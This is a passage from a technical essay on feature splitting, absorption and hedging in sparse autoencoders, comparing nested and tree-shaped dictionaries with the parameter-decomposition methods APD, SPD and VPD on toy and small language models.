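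| Relation between features | Parent and child | Any correlation |

The paper demonstrates hedging with a single-latent SAE and data with two features. When the second feature was a child of the first and occurred 20% of the time that the first did, the latent contained about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent. When the two features tended not to occur together, the latent contained a negative amount of the second. A stronger L1 penalty did not help in either case, because the mixing does not make the latent fire more often.

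To measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones. They compared this with an SAE trained for equally long without the extra latents, and subtracted the movement expected along random directions. Absorption does not change the parent latent's decoder direction, so it should not affect this measure. Hedging was by far the worst in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, and was still above zero at 65,536. The innermost dictionary used by Bussmann and colleagues has 2,048 latents, well within the range where hedging was worst.

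Hedging also distorts the children. In the three-latent example, latents 2 and 3 have to cancel the share of the wrong child that latent 1 adds. At the compromise solution, their directions have a cosine similarity of about −0.6, although $c_1$ and $c_2$ are perpendicular. *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports the same kind of distortion on artificial data with 20 features in a two-level tree. The Matryoshka SAE avoided absorption and kept parents separate from children, but gave siblings negative similarity.

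One remedy is to give the inner reconstructions less weight. Absorption adds a negative amount of the child feature to the parent's encoder row and hedging adds a positive amount, so the right weight can make them cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner reconstruction gave nearly perfect latents. For SAEs on Gemma with five nested levels, the best results came from multiplying the weight by about 0.75 at each step inwards, which gave the innermost level about a third of the outermost level's weight. Over ten training runs per setting, these SAEs did better than ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on splitting and on classification with a few latents, and absorption stayed low. But *Feature Hedging* also shows that one weight per level cannot always balance every family of features.

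### Building the tree into the dictionary

A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents but never records which child belongs to which parent. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, made the relation explicit. They started from an earlier finding that language models represent "corgi" as a "dog" direction plus a direction for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. In their design, every parent latent has a small SAE of its own, which runs only when the parent is active and keeps only its strongest child:

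$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \Big( z_j\, d_j + U_j\, \mathrm{SAE}_j(V_j\, x) \Big)$$

Here $z_j$ and $d_j$ are the parent's activation and direction. The matrix $V_j$ maps the activation vector into a space of four or eight dimensions, $\mathrm{SAE}_j$ picks one of 16 or 64 children there, and $U_j$ maps the result back. For example, one parent for marriage had children for divorce, engagement and marriage itself.

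On Gemma 2 2B, this design reconstructed activations better than a TopK SAE and had less absorption. It also had fewer separate latents for the same thing in different languages. When Muchane and colleagues compared the eight strongest latents on English sentences and their French translations, the tree-shaped SAE had about 3.8 in common and the TopK SAE 3.1. Reconstruction improved partly because the tree-shaped SAE can use more latents at once. Each of its 32 active parents can have an active child, so up to 64 latents are active, compared with 32 in the TopK SAE.

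*Tree SAE* uses a simpler rule, which sets a child's activation to zero unless its assigned parent is firing. The parents must also reconstruct the input without their children, much as in a Matryoshka SAE, and training periodically moves dead children to parents that need more children. On GPT-2 Small, Tree SAE reconstructed activations better than Matryoshka SAEs and matched them on splitting and absorption, but many of its latents were dead.

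The paper also shows that two latents can fire together without being parent and child. A latent for times, such as "today" and "morning", fired faintly whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" did, so firing together would have been enough to make the political latent its child. The researchers therefore trained a probe for each child's concept and required both latents' decoder directions to be among the five most similar to the probe. Many more pairs passed this test in their trees than in the other designs. Their training method partly explains this result, since they prove that their loss pushes pairs towards passing.

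The matching-pursuit SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical* has no assigned parents. It chooses latents one at a time, taking the latent most similar to what remains of the activation vector, subtracting its contribution and repeating:

$$r_{t+1} = r_t - (d_j \cdot r_t)\, d_j$$

The remainder $r_{t+1}$ is perpendicular to the direction just chosen, so a later latent captures what an earlier one left out. On the artificial tree, only this design recovered both the separation between levels and the similarities within them, as long as siblings did not overlap too much.

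This did not carry over to language. In the GPT-2 comparison in *Tree SAE*, matching pursuit gave the best reconstruction but clearly more splitting and absorption than an ordinary TopK SAE. The selection rule may explain this. Suppose an input is $p + c$ and the dictionary contains $p$, $c$ and the compound. The compound scores 1.41 and each part scores 1, so the SAE chooses the compound first, which leaves nothing for the parts to reconstruct. Costa and colleagues, who designed the matching pursuit SAE, presented it as a way to study features that ordinary SAEs fit poorly, not as a superior architecture.

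Martin-Linares and Ling looked for a set of broad latents that stays useful from one training run to the next. They trained a Matryoshka SAE and scored the latents in its smallest reconstruction by how strongly each affected the model's next-token loss. They kept the smallest group that accounted for 90% of the total score, froze its encoder rows, and retrained everything else from scratch. The kept latents take part in every nested reconstruction, but the method doesn't assign particular children to particular parents. They repeated this for seven cycles, and 197 latents were selected in both of the last two.

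SAEs built around this core had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs and did better on RAVEL, the editing test, although their latents were much harder to describe at the lowest L0. When the researchers used a random core of the same size, the SAEs almost stopped using it during training, so the 197 directions are useful. But this doesn't show that the core is unique, as canonical units would have to be, because each cycle inherited the directions from the one before. Independent runs finding the same latents would be stronger evidence.

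### Organising the splits

All of these designs keep the narrow latents. Claude 3 Sonnet's eleven San Francisco latents would probably all remain in a tree-shaped dictionary, under a twelfth for the city in general. The designs improve the broad latent, so that someone can use it as a detector without searching for its exceptions. The split count can therefore fall to one while the dictionary still has hundreds of latents for individual words.

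The children can become more atomic too. After absorption, a Labrador latent contains the "dog" direction, but in a tree it needs to contain only what distinguishes Labradors from other dogs. This works for strict hierarchies, but neither colour nor shape is a parent of the other. If each latent can have only one parent, "triangle" could still split into one latent under "red" and another under "blue".

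The researcher also still has to choose the level of detail. An ordinary SAE has one width to set, while a Matryoshka SAE has several, which together determine how general the early latents are.

### Could a well-tuned ordinary SAE do as well?

If broad latents disappear because L0 is too low, a researcher could raise L0 without changing the architecture. Peng and colleagues found parent and child latents together in large ordinary SAEs of embedding models, and their broad latent for "a" remained at every width when enough latents were active.

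Absorption rates on Gemma give this some support. Ordinary SAEs have much lower rates at a high L0, though partly because their latents become less selective. But a Matryoshka SAE reaches a rate of 0.05 with only 40 active latents, so nesting is useful for anyone who wants a code sparse enough to read.

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested SAEs trained on images against a list of requirements for a good hierarchy. Two of these are that a parent should fire whenever its child does, and that it should fire more strongly when its children do. The second detects a soft form of absorption, in which a strong child gradually weakens the parent without silencing it. The first-letter test misses such cases, so the low absorption rates for Matryoshka SAEs may somewhat understate the problem.

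They found that the latents of current SAEs generally provide a basis for sensible hierarchies, which supports the view that much of the structure is there without a built-in tree. But both forms of absorption systematically damaged the hierarchies, and the tests included SAEs designed to impose a hierarchy during training.

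## Would seeking simplicity in the weights avoid the problem?

Nested and tree-shaped dictionaries rearrange an SAE's latents but still decompose activations, which Bart and colleagues suspected was the deeper problem. They concluded from compounds such as the Einstein latent that SAEs may find common combinations of a network's basic units instead of the units themselves. If so, an SAE's latents show which properties occur together in the data, but not what the network computes.

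Lee Sharkey, a co-author of their post, has since worked on decomposing the network's weights instead. Weights are the numbers that are set during training and stay the same for every input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives feature splitting as one reason to study the weights, since they store whatever the network learns in training. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition*, an introduction to the approach, describes the goal as automatically breaking a network into all the elementary mechanisms it contains.

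In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference with a layer that only multiplies its input by a matrix. A transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input, can keep making its code sparser by adding latents for ever narrower ranges of input, even though the layer performs the same operation on all of them. They suggest defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. "Cat or car" would then be a feature only if the network had a mechanism dedicated to that combination.

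### Components that add up to the network

Their method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), treats all the weights as one long vector and writes it as a sum of components, $\theta = \sum_c P_c$. Training pushes the components towards three properties:

- **Faithfulness:** together they add up to the original weights.
- **Minimality:** on any one input, a few of them are enough to reproduce the network's output.
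- **Simplicity:** each component contains as little machinery as possible.

Braun and colleagues measure simplicity by rank. A rank-one matrix reads its input along a single direction and writes its output along a single direction, and a matrix of rank $r$ is a sum of $r$ such pieces and no fewer. The description length for an input is then

$$\sum_{\text{active } c}\Big(\log_2 C + \alpha \sum_l \operatorname{rank}(P_{c,l})\Big)$$

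where $C$ is the number of components and $l$ runs over the network's weight matrices. Naming an active component costs $\log_2 C$ bits, and $\alpha$ is the price of each unit of rank. Gradient-based training cannot minimise rank directly, so APD penalises the strengths of a component's rank-one pieces, each raised to a power below one.

This cost determines when two pieces should merge. Suppose that the network uses two rank-one pieces equally often, and that $q$ is the share of one piece's inputs on which it also uses the other. Merging them saves the cost of naming the second piece, but the description then includes both pieces whenever the network needs either. As *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* works out for the same cost, merging gives the shorter description if

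$$\alpha < \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 C}{2}$$

With 1,024 components, pieces that coincide half the time merge if $\alpha$ is below 5, and pieces that coincide 90% of the time merge if $\alpha$ is below 45.

The faithfulness condition discourages splitting because the components must sum to the original weights. An SAE can add a latent for "red square" to a dictionary that already has "red" and "square", but adding a weight component that contains both operations would count each of them twice. Ten copies of one operation, each handling a tenth of its inputs, fail for a similar reason. Full-strength copies would sum to ten times the original operation, and copies at a tenth of the strength would all have to be active on every input.

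A decomposition could still exploit a loophole by keeping ten full-strength copies and adding an eleventh component that subtracts nine of them but never counts as active. Braun and colleagues close this loophole with a stricter condition, under which removing inactive components, wholly or partly and in any combination, must leave the output unchanged. The ten copies fail this condition because leaving in two of them would double the output. There are far too many combinations to check, so APD uses gradients to estimate each component's influence and keeps the $k$ most influential.

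### Splitting in toy networks

Braun and colleagues first applied APD to toy models of superposition like those of Elhage and colleagues, where the correct decomposition has one component per feature. The components had an average cosine similarity with the correct directions of 0.998 in a model with five features in two dimensions, and 0.996 in one with 40 features in ten dimensions. The components were about 11% too small in the first model and 6% too small in the second, much as an L1 penalty shrinks an SAE's activations.

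A harder network used 50 neurons to compute 100 functions, each of which adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ to its own input $x$. APD found a component for each function, although some components also contained part of a second function. When the researchers spread the 50 neurons over two layers, more components represented two functions.

The results also depended on $k$, the average number of components used per input. Each input used one function on average. When $k$ was 1.28, APD spread some functions over several components. When $k$ was 1, more components contained two complete functions. So APD could either split or merge mechanisms depending on $k$, and nobody would know the right value in advance for a real network.

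*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) removed the need to choose $k$. SPD divides each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents. Small auxiliary networks predict each subcomponent's causal importance on the current input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (essential). Training multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its importance and 1, and requires the output to stay the same. This samples the combinations that APD could not check. A penalty keeps the importance values low.

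One test of splitting used the five-feature toy model with an added matrix that leaves its input unchanged. Two rank-one pieces are enough to build this matrix, and SPD used only two of its 20 available subcomponents. An SAE or transcoder could have kept dividing the inputs. APD failed to find the right mechanisms in this model.

The two methods also gave different results for the network with 100 functions. APD divided the matrix applied to the neurons' outputs into about 100 components, roughly one per function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that the network uses together, equivalent to a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD's answer was wrong because of a poor choice of $k$. They had been unsure beforehand which answer to expect, so the correct decomposition was not entirely known even in a toy model.

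SPD had a similar weakness. It also split the output matrix into roughly one piece per function when Bushnaq and colleagues made the importance penalty too strong, and a single function activated many subcomponents of the input matrix when they made the penalty too weak. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* later traced most of the splitting under a strong penalty to a training flaw that let the multipliers fall slightly below zero. Keeping them at zero or above largely removed that splitting.

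### A whole language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, published in May 2026, extended the approach from toy networks to a complete small language model. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, about half as many as GPT-2 Small. The researchers decomposed about 28 million of these parameters, but not the rest, which convert tokens to vectors and back.

The VPD method adds an adversary to SPD. As well as removing supposedly unimportant subcomponents at random, it searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage and trains the decomposition to withstand it. Of 38,912 available subcomponents, about 10,000 remained in use, with an average of 205 used on each token. Running the model on only the subcomponents with nonzero importance raised its prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

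The researchers then compared VPD directly with transcoders, increasing the capacity of each eightfold. They counted two parts as a match if the directions they write to had a cosine similarity above 0.5:

| | VPD | Per-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Parts in use as capacity grows | Steady at 6,500 to 7,000 | Grow almost in proportion |
| Parts of the smallest version with more than one match in the largest | 2.7% | 57.0% |
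| Average similarity of best matches between random seeds | 0.48 | 0.81 |

(The first row uses a different threshold for "in use" from the figure of 10,000 above.)

The steady count is the best evidence that VPD avoids the kind of splitting that grows with the dictionary. Sparsity and reconstruction also stayed about the same, even though VPD left the extra capacity unused. However, even the smallest version had room for 19,456 subcomponents, far more than it used. Testing a version with room for fewer than 6,500 would show whether VPD, like a small SAE, combines mechanisms when it runs out of space.

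The low figure in the second row may partly reflect disagreement between runs, which makes it weaker evidence than it looks. If a subcomponent's best match in another run typically has a similarity of only 0.48, many subcomponents will have no match above 0.5, let alone two. Transcoders trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, agreed no better across seeds (0.44), so the training objective probably explains much of the disagreement.

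The researchers describe parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" in an announcement narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026). In their paper, they are more cautious about how well the method works even at 67 million parameters.

### Penalty weights instead of dictionary size

VPD's steady count shows that capacity no longer determines the level of detail, but the penalties still influence it. Braun and colleagues describe $\alpha$ as controlling the resolution of the decomposition. When $\alpha$ is zero, all components merge into one, the original network, and as $\alpha$ approaches infinity, every component becomes a single rank-one piece. VPD uses the same criterion afterwards to group its subcomponents into larger components. The researchers did not tune $\alpha$ carefully because they could usually interpret the subcomponents without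 grouping them.

The subcomponents depend on a further penalty. One rank-one subcomponent can do two unrelated jobs, for example one when its input is positive and another when it is negative. To break up such subcomponents, VPD adds a penalty of about $n\log_2(1+n)$ for each subcomponent that the model needs on $n$ tokens of a batch. The penalty is about 9,970 for one subcomponent needed on 1,000 tokens, but about 8,970 in total for two needed on 500 tokens each. According to the researchers, setting this penalty too low tends to leave fewer subcomponents, each with too many meanings.

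The penalty cannot distinguish between two unrelated jobs and one general job that the network performs on two kinds of input. Suppose that a network detects dogs by reading along direction $p$, that Labradors add direction $l$ and poodles add direction $q$, and that all three are perpendicular and of length one. The reading direction then splits exactly:

$$p = \tfrac12(p + l - q) + \tfrac12(p - l + q)$$

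The first part reads 1 on a Labrador, $p + l$, and 0 on a poodle, $p + q$, while the second part does the reverse. The parts add up to the original, each input needs only one of them, and removing the other, wholly or partly, changes nothing. This split satisfies all the conditions that were supposed to prevent splitting, and the frequency penalty favours it.

The example works only if "dog" and the breed always have the same relative strength, and compound latents in an SAE have much the same limitation. A dog of no particular breed would also need both parts. So VPD's constraints permit some splitting, but its trained decompositions may not contain much of it.

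VPD left at least one very general mechanism whole, even though the frequency penalty favored splitting it by context. In the second layer's attention, the part of the model that moves information between tokens, two subcomponents together direct attention to recent tokens. One is in use on 96.7% of tokens and the other on 99.8%. When the researchers removed one of them, attention to recent tokens fell sharply.

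The argument against splitting also requires the output to survive any combination of removals, and VPD achieves this only partly. After 20 steps of searching for damaging removals, the modified model's predictions had a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original's, and after 160 steps it was 25. The researchers think requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because an adversary could combine tiny amounts of interference from many unused mechanisms, but they do not know how much robustness is enough.

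A more demanding test would hold capacity fixed and vary the penalty weights. If the number of subcomponents in use stayed near 7,000 over a wide range of settings, it would more likely be a property of the network than of the loss. If it changed steadily with the weights, researchers would still be choosing the number, but through the penalties instead of the dictionary size.

The researchers doubt that a network must have one correct decomposition. They suggest it may have a whole space of equally good ones, all faithful to its computation, which would explain some of the disagreement between seeds. Rank is also an imperfect measure of simplicity because, as Braun and colleagues point out, the same computation can have a higher rank if the network spreads it over two layers instead of one. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, finding a principled, general measure of how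 simple a computation is remains an open problem.
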